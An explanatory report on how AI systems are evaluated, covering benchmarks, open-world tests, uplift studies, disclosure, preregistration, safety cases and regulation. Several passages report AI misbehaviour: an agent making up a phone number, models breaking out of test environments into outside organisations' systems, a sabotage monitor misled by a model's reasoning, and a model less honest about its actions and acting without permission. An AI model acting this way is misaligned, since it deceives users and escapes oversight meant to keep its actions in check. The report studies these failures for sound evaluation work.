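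How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on whether someone reviews its output before it is used. A programmer can read a coding agent's suggestions and discard the bad ones, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be very useful. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the same agent could be unacceptable if it acted without review and its failures were unpredictable.

### Giving an agent a real job

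These measures still come from benchmarks. Some researchers instead give an agent a long, realistic task and study closely what it does. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call these *open-world evaluations* in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. An open-world evaluation usually has one or a few tasks, allows people to help with incidental obstacles, and relies more on reading the logs than on a score. In one example, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop with real customers and money.

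Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple phone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions had nothing to do with the agent's ability, such as when Apple's rules required a person or the scaffold crashed. In the fifth, the agent had lost track of where its login details were stored. An automated benchmark would probably have had to remove such obstacles in advance or count them as failures, which is one way a benchmark can understate what an agent can do. Allowing help also has a drawback, since someone must decide which obstacles are incidental. The researchers acknowledge that blaming the scaffold for the crash was a judgment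 call.

The logs also showed problems that were not apparent from Apple's approval. When the agent had to enter a phone number in a form, it made one up instead of asking for one. The researchers had told it that they were evaluating it and would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this. The finished app also has a sound switch that does nothing.

The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and nearly all the rest was spent repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Setup also took eight hours of human work. Anthropic's attempt to have agents write a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run) cost about $20,000. At such prices, few evaluators can afford hundreds of runs.

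One success shows that a system can do a task but gives little information about how often it would succeed. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, so at the usual 95% confidence level, one success rules out only success rates below 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that these evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than two agents' results differ from each other.

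Other teams can't easily reproduce the results either. Apple could change its review process, and a future agent could find the published account of the experiment online. The researchers released the full logs, so outsiders can check their interpretation but can't rerun the same test. Kapoor and colleagues see this as a trade-off for realism and recommend these evaluations as a supplement to benchmarks. They are mainly useful as an early warning. The researchers told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, since agents may soon be able to submit apps in large numbers.

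### People working with and without AI

An agent's score is also a poor guide to how much faster a person works with its help. In a study with data from February to June 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 20% longer on their tasks when they used AI tools. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified items on their own. METR thinks the gap between automatic scores and maintainers' decisions makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

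*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with a larger study that METR started in August 2025 with newer tools. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If they were the people AI helps most, the study would underestimate how much AI helps. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once, so nobody could reliably say how long each task had taken.

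Becker and colleagues concluded that the new data gave an unreliable signal. The earlier finding of a 20% slowdown therefore applies to early-2025 tools, and the attempt to update it failed partly because the tools had become popular.

In a later design, nobody has to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task, making a model-training script run faster, and eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

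Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the difference to the model, provided the groups were large enough for chance differences between them to even out. But the pilot compares two AI models, so it can't show how either compares with working alone. It also uses a single task whose result a computer can measure, so it shares automated benchmarks' bias towards work that is easy to check. Repeating it is difficult because each participant needs a full working day, and nobody can do the task as a newcomer twice.

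### Studies inside an organisation

The most direct evidence comes from watching a system at work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The investigation took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

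In the same investigation, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Both figures can be right, because a researcher can write code much faster while the whole project still waits for experiments to finish. But the staff estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, with no comparison group, so it is much weaker evidence than a randomised study would give.

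Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on missing material. This is more open than a company's own announcement usually is, but another team could not reproduce the assessment from what METR published. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

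A true field trial would add a comparison group. The retailer could randomly assign half of its refund requests to the agent and half to staff, and have an auditor check the payments in both groups. This would test the agent with the retailer's own customers, order system and policy, including customers who lie. It would also expose those customers to the agent's mistakes, and the auditor would still need the about 600 faultless cases that the 1-in-200 claim requires. The result would apply to that shop during those months. If the vendor changed the model or customers learned to push the agent harder, the manager would have to run the trial again.

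## Does open, repeatable evaluation lead to better decisions?

The refund manager could pay for a trial in her own shop, but most people who buy, release or restrict AI systems rely on tests that somebody else ran. Many researchers and government institutes want evaluators to publish enough about those tests for outsiders to check them and run them again. They expect better decisions to follow, by an argument with five steps:

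1. People decide whether to use or release an AI system partly on the basis of reported scores.
2. Those scores contain errors that the people who reported them missed.
3. If evaluators publish their materials and records, others can find the errors by reading them or by rerunning the test.
4. Readers can then correct the score, or give it less weight.
5. The improvement in decisions is worth more than the checking costs.

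### What a more accurate report is worth

Suppose the manager thinks the vendor's agent is equally likely to be suitable or unsuitable for her shop. Deploying a suitable agent gains the retailer 1 unit, say £50,000, and deploying an unsuitable one loses 3 units. If she knows nothing else, the average result of deploying is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 unit, so she should decline.

She then gets a test report of a kind that passes 90% of suitable agents and 50% of unsuitable ones. A pass raises the chance that the agent is suitable from 50% to 64%. With these stakes she needs at least 75% to break even, so she should decline whether the agent passes or fails, and the report is worth nothing to her. Now suppose outside scrutiny cuts the false passes to 10%. For 100 agents, half of them suitable:

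| | Original report | After scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable agents that pass | 45 | 45 |
| Unsuitable agents that pass | 25 | 5 |
| Chance that an agent that passes is suitable | 64% | 90% |
| Result of deploying every agent that passes | −30 units | +30 units |
| Value of the report per decision, if she uses it well | 0 | 0.30 |

If f is the share of unsuitable agents that pass, the report is worth 0.45 − 1.5f per decision, or nothing if that number is negative. Its value reaches zero when f is 30%, so cutting f from 50% to 35% would make the report more accurate without changing any decision. Below 30%, each cut of 10 percentage points adds 0.15 per decision.

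A careless reader gains more from scrutiny than a careful one. A manager who deploys every agent that passes loses 0.30 per decision with the original report and gains 0.30 with the better one, a difference of 0.60. Scrutiny matters less when mistakes do less harm. If deploying an unsuitable agent lost the manager only half a unit, the same cut in false passes would be worth 0.10 per decision.

These gains depend on scrutiny removing the cause of the false passes. If a bug in the scorer gives credit for refunding the wrong order, another team can find it in the code. But if every simulated customer deserves a refund, rerunning the test leaves the 50% unchanged. Reading the test items would reveal the problem, but the manager would learn only to ignore the report. To gain the 0.30, somebody has to add simulated customers whom the agent should refuse.

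The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group, tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says that the highest-stakes choices were about what to measure, and that existing benchmarks were not built to detect this kind of discrimination. A well-run test can therefore miss the harms that matter most. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, starts with an organisation's own goals and gives a four-stage method for building a test around them.

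### Scores in real decisions

There is reasonable evidence that people use benchmark scores to make decisions. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that organisations increasingly use automated benchmarks to support buying and deployment decisions. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for US federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement. Developers also use results. They may add safeguards when a model appears very capable at hacking or biology, or postpone its release if it behaves badly, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

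These accounts describe what scores are for, but they don't show how often a score changed a decision. Price or an existing contract may settle many purchases before anyone reads a report.

There is stronger evidence that scores contain errors their authors missed. OpenAI audited two versions of SWE-bench, both of which it had recommended, and found widespread faults. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, the results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

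Readers can't tell from that figure whether anyone was wrong, because two organisations can use different protocols and both report honestly. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. For most published scores, readers therefore have no second result that could make them suspicious.

### What outsiders need to see

Several public bodies have tried to list what an evaluator should publish. NIST's draft AI 800-2, from January 2026, divides evaluation into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST did not appear to have published a final version by early December.

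The draft's most useful advice for outsiders is in its reporting stage. It encourages evaluators to publish the result on each item as well as the average, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also calls for *qualified claims*, which go no further than the test supports. Princeton University researchers want NIST to go further on both points. They argue that nobody can properly check an agent's safety without transcripts, so releasing them should be a precondition for safety claims. They also want evaluators to report whether a person will review the system's work, and to stop presenting a single run as proof of reliable ability.

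The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its guidance in July 2026. The guidance builds on NIST's draft, is aimed mainly at independent evaluators and covers records in more detail. The network recommends that evaluators keep the logs of any language model used for marking, as well as those of the system under test. It also recommends that they label each log as a debugging run, a development run or the final run, and record the settings they tried and dropped. Without those labels, an outsider can't tell a planned final result from the best of several attempts.

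The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results. The AAIMES Network gives that subject more attention in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the Canadian government's website. The Network recommends that evaluators be open by default and state, at a minimum, the test's purpose, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest.

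Together the three documents ask for most of the following, and each kind of disclosure helps with a different fault:

| What the evaluator publishes | What a reader could find |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the test and the use it represents | A vendor quoting a score for a job that the test did not cover |
| The items, or samples and an account of who wrote them | Tasks that don't match the claim, and wrong answer keys |
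| Model version, host, prompts, settings and budget | Differences in setup that explain a gap between two scores |
| The result on each item | How far the score moves without the faulty items |
| Full logs, including the scorer's | Copied answers, crashes, refusals and bad marking |
| Settings tried and dropped | A score that is the best of many attempts |
| The evaluator's ties to the developer | A reason to want a second opinion |

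Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the published results they analysed lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce them, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties had supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

The 96.5% figure does not mean that 96.5% of scores are wrong. An unreported temperature setting probably matters little on GPQA-Diamond, where Epoch AI found only small effects, but an unreported scaffold can matter a great deal in a test of agents. The figure also depends on what reaches the public databases that the system reads, so the system may count a setting as missing even though the developer reported it deep in a long PDF.

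Evaluation Cards is an attempt to fix the problem without asking evaluators to fill in more forms, which Reuel and colleagues say few have historically done. The system gathers public records automatically and traces every score through five levels. For example, readers can follow GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to the family of MATH tests, then to Artificial Analysis, the company that published the score, then to a 500-question version, the advanced-maths portion, and finally the scoring rule, which was plain accuracy. The system flags missing settings, though it cannot recover them if nobody published them, and warns when two scores with the same label came from different setups.

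Even when the materials are public, a benchmark may be difficult to rerun. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) cites an earlier assessment in which 17 of 24 benchmarks lacked easy-to-run scripts for reproducing their original results.

### A search through stored runs

The events of July 2026 are a good test of whether records help people find errors. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment that should have been isolated and had reached another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its own stored cybersecurity tests for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its models could have had internet access, and found three incidents in which they had entered outside organisations' systems. The prompts had told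 the models that they had no internet connection, but a mistake in setting up a partner's test environment had left one open.

Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Anthropic could find them because it had kept complete records and searched them all. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and identified the three incidents the next day.

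In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an independent investigation, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first scan had missed, and a fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and scanned them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

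The records also led Anthropic to correct its explanation. In July it had said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe the real systems were part of the exercise. Its researchers later restarted the models from chosen points in the stored transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. The researchers concluded that the models had been biased towards the convenient belief that nothing was real. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's own statements.

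This is the clearest case of openness changing decisions. A competitor's disclosure prompted the search, and preparing the records for an outside reader exposed a gap in it. Anthropic then added pre-release tests for the behaviour and set new requirements for its testing partners. But the incidents concerned the safety of the test setup, so they are weak evidence on whether openness makes scores more accurate. No outsider found anything in the logs, because the logs were private. The earliest incident was in January, and neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed it for months, although it was on record throughout.

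Automated monitors can also misread a complete record. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. They would have missed one of the four incidents because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

### Writing the plan down first

Rerunning a published test can't reveal the tests that a developer ran and left out. Suppose a developer tries a new model on ten unrelated benchmarks, and the model is no better than the old one on any of them. If each benchmark has a 5% chance of showing a convincing gain by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the developer publishes only that benchmark, readers won't see the other nine results. An outside team may well reproduce the gain, because the luck may come from which items the benchmark includes.

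Carro and colleagues find that the largest developers say very little in recent reports about why they chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others. When they give a reason, it is mostly that a benchmark is popular. The researchers compare this with medicine, where drug companies had strong incentives to hide results showing that a drug did not work or had side effects. Most countries now require companies to register the methods and analysis plans for clinical trials in advance, and psychology and physics have adopted similar practices. Such *preregistration* tends to reduce false positives.

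Their protocol for AI has evaluators set goals, design the test and write a project plan, then register the plan before running anything. Evaluators can change the plan later if they record the change and the reason for it. The Network's stricter definition has evaluators document, review and approve both the experiments and a draft report before they start setting up the model for testing.

Preregistration is hard to combine with elicitation because nobody knows in advance which prompt will work best. But an evaluator can leave the prompts open and still register which items are for tuning, which are for the final score, and how much effort each model will get. A more serious weakness is that a company could register a test whose result it already knows, because developers test their models throughout training. Independent evaluators who first see a model shortly before its release have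 less opportunity to do this. Registering before testing also matters because documents that evaluators complete afterwards can make poor practice look respectable, as Carro and colleagues warn of standard reporting forms.

### Open and secret test sets

Publishing a benchmark's items lets outsiders find faulty ones, but it also lets the answers leak into training data. An evaluator can't fully avoid both unnoticed faults and leaked answers with the same items.

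One answer is to keep the data secret and let a neutral body run the test. NIST (2026) launched such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation, in July. Organisations submit datasets that nobody else can see, together with a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on the data and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. It started with one model and three tests, covering quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in video. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and plans to add them in four phases as capacity allows.

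NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect results on these tasks to resemble results on new data and tasks. Blind testing prevents one cause of inflated scores, but it can't ensure that the three tasks represent a buyer's needs.

Companies that build tests make a similar case for secrecy. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale AI developed it with CAISI, since renamed and now abbreviated CAISSI. Scale's head of policy says that withholding the data lets people trust the results, because models overfit to widely distributed tests. He is right about overfitting, but his company also sells its skill at writing tests. The best models score about 67% on DualChem. If some of its answer keys are wrong, as in many public benchmarks, outsiders can't find out.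 OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro because it had access to the tasks.

Ghosh (2026), writing for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, argues the opposite in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*. Private methods, code and data make evaluations harder for others to scrutinise or build on. Open ones give people writing a new test a starting point, so they can spend their effort on expert knowledge and checking.

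A compromise is to publish some items and hold back the rest, as the AAIMES Network post recommends. The hidden items provide a clean score and a check on the published ones. Suppose an evaluator publishes a random 300 of 600 items, and a model released a year later scores 80% on those and 70% on the hidden 300. The 10-point gap has a 95% interval of about 7 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation and leaked answers are a likely one, whereas a 5-point gap could be due to either.

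According to the post, the hidden share needs to be large because developers can use the published items to generate similar ones for training. How large is still an open question. Hidden items also become less secret with use, because an evaluator who sends them to a commercial service reveals them to the company hosting the model and must trust it not to train on them. She could publish the items when she retires them, which would let outsiders audit old scores even if they can't check current ones.

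### Details that could help an attacker

Some test questions are too dangerous to publish because the correct answers would explain how to make a weapon or break into a computer system. The AAIMES Network suggests deciding what to share based on who will read it. The public gets enough to understand the result, and trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more under controls. The developer may need every detail of a weakness to repair it. For a dangerous test set, the evaluator can describe how experts wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps publish invented examples.

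Anthropic handled the 2026 incidents similarly. It gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff and published the transcript of one incident, but withheld the others to protect the organisations affected.

This means ordinary readers trust the people who did the checking instead of checking for themselves. That can still be much better than trusting the developer alone, but readers need to know who the checkers are and who pays them. For this reason, the AAIMES Network asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. NPR describes an imbalance of power between outside evaluators and the companies whose models they assess.

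### Protocols that reveal too little

A common protocol, like a shared scaffold, may suit some models badly. The Network therefore separates how a system produces its answers from how the evaluator marks them. The marking should always be the same, but the prompts and settings should be the same only when the comparison calls for it. OpenAI similarly distinguishes three kinds of claim, which need different scaffolds and budgets.

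When the protocol for a test of dangerous abilities is too weak, more unsafe models wrongly pass as safe. If regulators treat a model as safe to release when it fails a hacking test, a standard token budget that is too small can make a capable model look harmless. Other laboratories that follow the protocol will get the same result, which makes the mistake more convincing. In the worked decision, the share of unsuitable systems that pass would rise above 50%.

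Evaluators can avoid this by reporting two results, one from the common protocol and one from their best attempt to draw out the model's ability, along with how much effort that attempt took. If they can produce only one, the choice should depend on the decision it will inform. For a regulator deciding about a hacking tool, the best attempt matters more, even if it is harder for others to reproduce.

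### Whether readers can use what they learn

Finding an error improves a decision only if the decision-maker knows how to use that information. Even honestly reported statistics are easy to misuse. The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly may look better, but the intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

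That is sound advice for 100 questions, but a reader who always dismisses a difference when the intervals overlap will sometimes dismiss a real one. With 1,000 questions, the interval for 83% runs from about 80.7% to 85.3%, and the interval for 87% from about 84.9% to 89.1%. These overlap slightly, but the interval for the 4-point gap runs from about 0.9 to 7.1 points, which excludes zero.

Less technical readers face a larger problem, because a report full of careful qualifications may still reach them as a pass or a fail. Corporate Compliance Insights, a publication for people who manage legal and business risk, warns that a passing score can create the wrong kind of confidence, and advises them to ask whether the evaluation was designed to provide the information the organisation needed. Specialists can't always say how far to discount a result either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research,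 a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test.

Better presentation of results may improve decisions. Evaluation Cards has one display for researchers and another for policy readers, and was refined through interviews with 12 people in technical, developer and policy roles. NFHA points out that NIST's draft addresses technical staff, and wants legal and compliance teams to help set the objectives. NFHA also wants the guidance to recommend what to do when a test finds that a system is harmful or unfit for its purpose.

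There seems to be very little direct research on whether open, repeatable evaluation improves decisions. Reuel and colleagues counted missing information, and the medical evidence that Carro and colleagues cite is about false findings in research, not buyers' choices. Audits show that scrutiny corrects scores, but the idea that managers then turn down more bad systems is mostly an inference.

Researchers could test whether full reports improve decisions by giving one group of purchasing staff bare scores and another group full reports on the same systems, then counting how many unsuitable systems each group approved. If full reports cut the share of unsuitable systems approved from 50% to 30%, about 90 decisions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. The main difficulty would be finding systems whose record in use is already well known, because researchers need that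 record to tell which approvals were mistakes.

### Who pays for the checking

In the worked decision, with a unit of £50,000, the accurate report was worth £15,000 to the retailer. Checking isn't worthwhile for her alone if it costs more than that.

The cost of an evaluation depends heavily on the claim being tested. If each customer costs 20p in tokens, running the agent on 600 new customers costs £120, and nearly all the expense is in writing the customers and checking the payments. Comparing two strong agents costs much more. Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of all 500 tasks. At $10 a task, roughly what Britain's AI Security Institute paid on average for its longer hacking runs, those runs would cost $45,000 for each agent.

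Requirements to publish and rerun everything could therefore favour large developers, which can afford them, over small firms with good products. The AAIMES Network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources. It says researchers have not settled which of its recommendations these evaluators should prioritise, or whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. It would match the amount of disclosure to the system's potential impact and risk, so a tool that suggests birthday cards would need to disclose much less than one that pays refunds. Keeping logs and recording the model version takes very little effort in either case. Upkeep is harder to avoid, because NFHA warns that a provider may withdraw a language model used for marking, which breaks the test until somebody chooses and checks a replacement.

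An audit that costs too much for one retailer can be worthwhile for several. Suppose an audit of the refund agent costs £40,000 and cuts the false passes to 10%, which is worth £15,000 to each retailer. One retailer would lose £25,000 by commissioning it alone, but the audit would be worth £45,000 to three retailers with similar shops, more than it costs. Each would prefer another to pay, and once the audit is public nobody can charge later users for it, so trade bodies and governments have a good reason to fund shared tests. NIST's blind testing programme works this way. An organisation that supplies a dataset gets measurements of leading models on its own task without running the evaluation itself.

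## What benchmarks can and cannot contribute to assurance

Even if several retailers share the cost of a careful test, it will give the refund manager evidence for only part of her decision. The test shows how the agent treats simulated customers, but not whether the payment system would block a £4,000 refund or whether anyone in the shop would notice if the agent started paying forged claims on a Saturday night. She has to list everything that must be true for the agent to be acceptable and find evidence for each item.

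### Building the argument

Companies in aviation and nuclear power commonly set out this reasoning in a *safety case*, an assurance case about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context is part of the claim, so a good case for an agent that refunds clothes doesn't show that an agent that refunds flights is acceptably safe.

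*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes the same discipline for developers of the most capable AI, and counts a system as safe enough if it does not pose unacceptable risk. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can argue that the system stays within that limit. The manager did this when she set a limit of 1 wrong payment in 200.

Her argument starts with a top claim that names the system, the use and the limit. For example, version 3 of the vendor's agent, connected to the retailer's order system, can handle refunds for clothing under £100 while paying out wrongly in fewer than 1 in 200 cases. She then breaks this claim into sub-claims and attaches evidence to each. Beside the evidence she lists the ways it could mislead her, which safety engineers call *defeaters*. She must either rule out each one or accept it openly.

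| Sub-claim | What a benchmark adds | Other evidence she needs | How the evidence could mislead her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can apply the returns policy | Strong support, from about 600 new simulated customers | An audit of payments in a trial | Real customers behave differently from simulated ones |
| It did not get worse after an update | Strong support, from the same customers and protocol before and after | A record of which version is running | The update harms a kind of customer missing from the test |
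| It behaves the same when it does not think it is in a test | Weak support | Logs of real conversations | The model may recognise a test without writing that down |
| It resists customers who lie or push | Weak support, for tricks the test's authors thought of | People paid to try to cheat it | Fraudsters invent new tricks after launch |
| It cannot pay more than £100 | None | Inspection of the payment system, and attempts at forbidden payments | Another route to the payment system may have no limit |
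| Staff notice wrong payments within a day | None | Planted wrong payments | Staff look harder when they know about the exercise |
| Staff can stop the agent and take over | None | A drill on a busy day | Staff who took part may leave |
| The retailer and vendor can handle a serious incident | None | A written plan, a rehearsal and the contract | Nobody follows the plan under pressure |
| The vendor controls what it changes and gives warning | None | The vendor's own procedures and release records | The vendor chooses which records to show |

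A benchmark works well for checking updates because many of its flaws affect the old and new versions equally. If the answer key is wrong for three customers, both versions lose the same three points. Suppose the old version handles 590 of 600 customers correctly, and the new one gets five of those wrong and fixes none of the old mistakes. If the update made no real difference, each changed result would be equally likely to be an improvement or a new error, and all five would be errors only about 3% of the time.

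Updates sometimes make models worse. In autumn 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newer model was less honest with users about what it had done and more often went ahead without asking permission.

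Unlike a benchmark score, the payment limit guarantees a maximum loss whatever the model does. If the agent handles 1,000 requests a day and can pay at most £100 on each, the retailer can lose at most £100,000 a day. A daily limit of £5,000 on all payments together cuts that to £5,000.

Controls can also reduce how much benchmark evidence is needed. The retailer could check each claim against the warehouse's list of returned parcels before paying. If this check blocks more than half of the agent's wrong payments, it is enough for the agent to err in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, and about 300 faultless test customers would support that. The manager can test the check by planting 20 wrong payments. A check that blocked only half of wrong payments in the long run would block 15 or more of the 20 about 2% of the time, so blocking 15 would be good evidence that the real check blocks more than half.

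The shorter route also has weaknesses. Each of the two tests could support a false claim up to 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one does may be close to 10%. The planted mistakes also have to resemble the agent's real ones. If she plants refunds for parcels that never came back, but the agent's real mistake is to accept returned coats that the customer has worn for a month, the check will do very well on the planted mistakes and block none of the real ones.

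Safety cases for AI are much less mature than those for aircraft. *Safety Cases*, written by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that such cases can help show decision-makers that a system is safe, but leaves open questions about the method. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. A safety case is easier to make for the refund agent, because a wrong refund has a known cost and the retailer can usually discover it.

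### What a pass and a fail are worth

A test can give strong evidence when a model passes but weak evidence when it fails. Suppose a test measures whether a model can break into a certain kind of computer system, and the model is equally likely to have or lack this ability. With a poor scaffold and a small budget, perhaps 60% of capable models pass. About 2% of incapable models also pass, through a shortcut that the evaluators miss.

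| | Capable models that pass | Chance of the ability after a pass | Chance of the ability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | 60% | 97% | 29% |
| Strong elicitation | 95% | 98% | 5% |

Better elicitation makes a fail much more informative but hardly changes how strongly a pass indicates ability. A model that fails under weak elicitation still has a nearly one-in-three chance of being able to do the task, so the fail is a poor basis for calling it harmless. A pass is convincing only if incapable models rarely pass through shortcuts. If shortcuts let 20% of them pass instead of 2%, a pass under weak elicitation would leave a 75% chance that the model is capable.

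The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments for developers of the most capable models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what a likely attacker could do, for instance by adjusting the scaffold, tools, computing budget or further training.

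For the refund manager, a failure is stronger evidence than a success. Her claim is about what the agent will do every day, and a single correct refund doesn't show that it will keep getting them right, whereas a genuine wrong payment shows that it can make mistakes. The vendor can't excuse a bad result by saying that a better scaffold would have fixed it, unless it is going to sell her that scaffold. A record with no wrong payments helps only if it covers hundreds of customers.

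A developer who argues that a model is safe because it is too weak to do harm relies on the model failing dangerous-capability tests, and failures are the easiest results to get by accident. This argument is also becoming harder to make as models grow more capable. Once a model passes those tests, the developer has to show that its safeguards and controls work, and most of the evidence for that comes from outside benchmarks.

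### What the rules and schemes require

The EU Code of Practice is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin a year later. Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour".

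| Requirement | Meaning | Examples of how to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as possible within the test setting and free of flaws in method | Large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, keeping test data out of training, close reading of the logs |
| External validity | The result can stand in for the model's behavior outside the test | A record of how the test environment differs from real use |
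| Reproducibility | Other researchers can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | Reproduction by independent parties, or secure release of the data, code and methods to the EU's AI Office |

The Code's definition covers most of the faults that can make a score misleading. But a developer can satisfy the reproducibility requirement by giving materials to the AI Office, so the public may never be able to check the result. The definition also omits construct validity. A refund test in which every customer deserves a refund could be accurate and reproducible, and would fail the Code's requirements only on external validity.

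The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, whom it defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for developers that can't appoint a qualified evaluator and one for models that are "similarly safe" to a model that has already complied. The developer itself must demonstrate this similarity, partly through comparable performance on benchmarks. Benchmark scores can thus help a developer avoid outside evaluation, and contamination or weak elicitation would matter a great deal in that case.

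The Code applies to developers of powerful models and has little to offer someone buying a refund agent. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes standards and sells assessments against them, launched three schemes on 14 October 2026 that come closer. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes them:

- An assessment of high-risk biometric systems under the EU AI Act. BSI is still seeking official status as an assessor under the Act, so for now the service only helps companies prepare.
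- A performance test for finished applications such as chatbots, including the organisation's own data, prompts and safeguards. It can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of toxic language.
- An assessment of how well a company manages the risks of one product, which leads to a certificate and BSI's Mark of Trust.

The performance test comes closest to what the manager needs because it covers the whole application. However, its listed measures are mostly about text, and an agent can write a correct and polite message while refunding the wrong order. The risk assessment would look at controls, but it would not replace her 600 customers. Biometric Update warns that such services aren't interchangeable and advises buyers to ask what the assessor examined, against which requirements, and who will recognise the certificate. BSI promotes its schemes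 with a survey finding that 67% of business leaders would trust AI tools more after outside validation, which is evidence of demand for certificates but little evidence of their quality.

In the United States, the main commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord asks developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether those controls work. Internal teams are to deal with the risks that come to light, and an independent board committee is to oversee the findings and the response.

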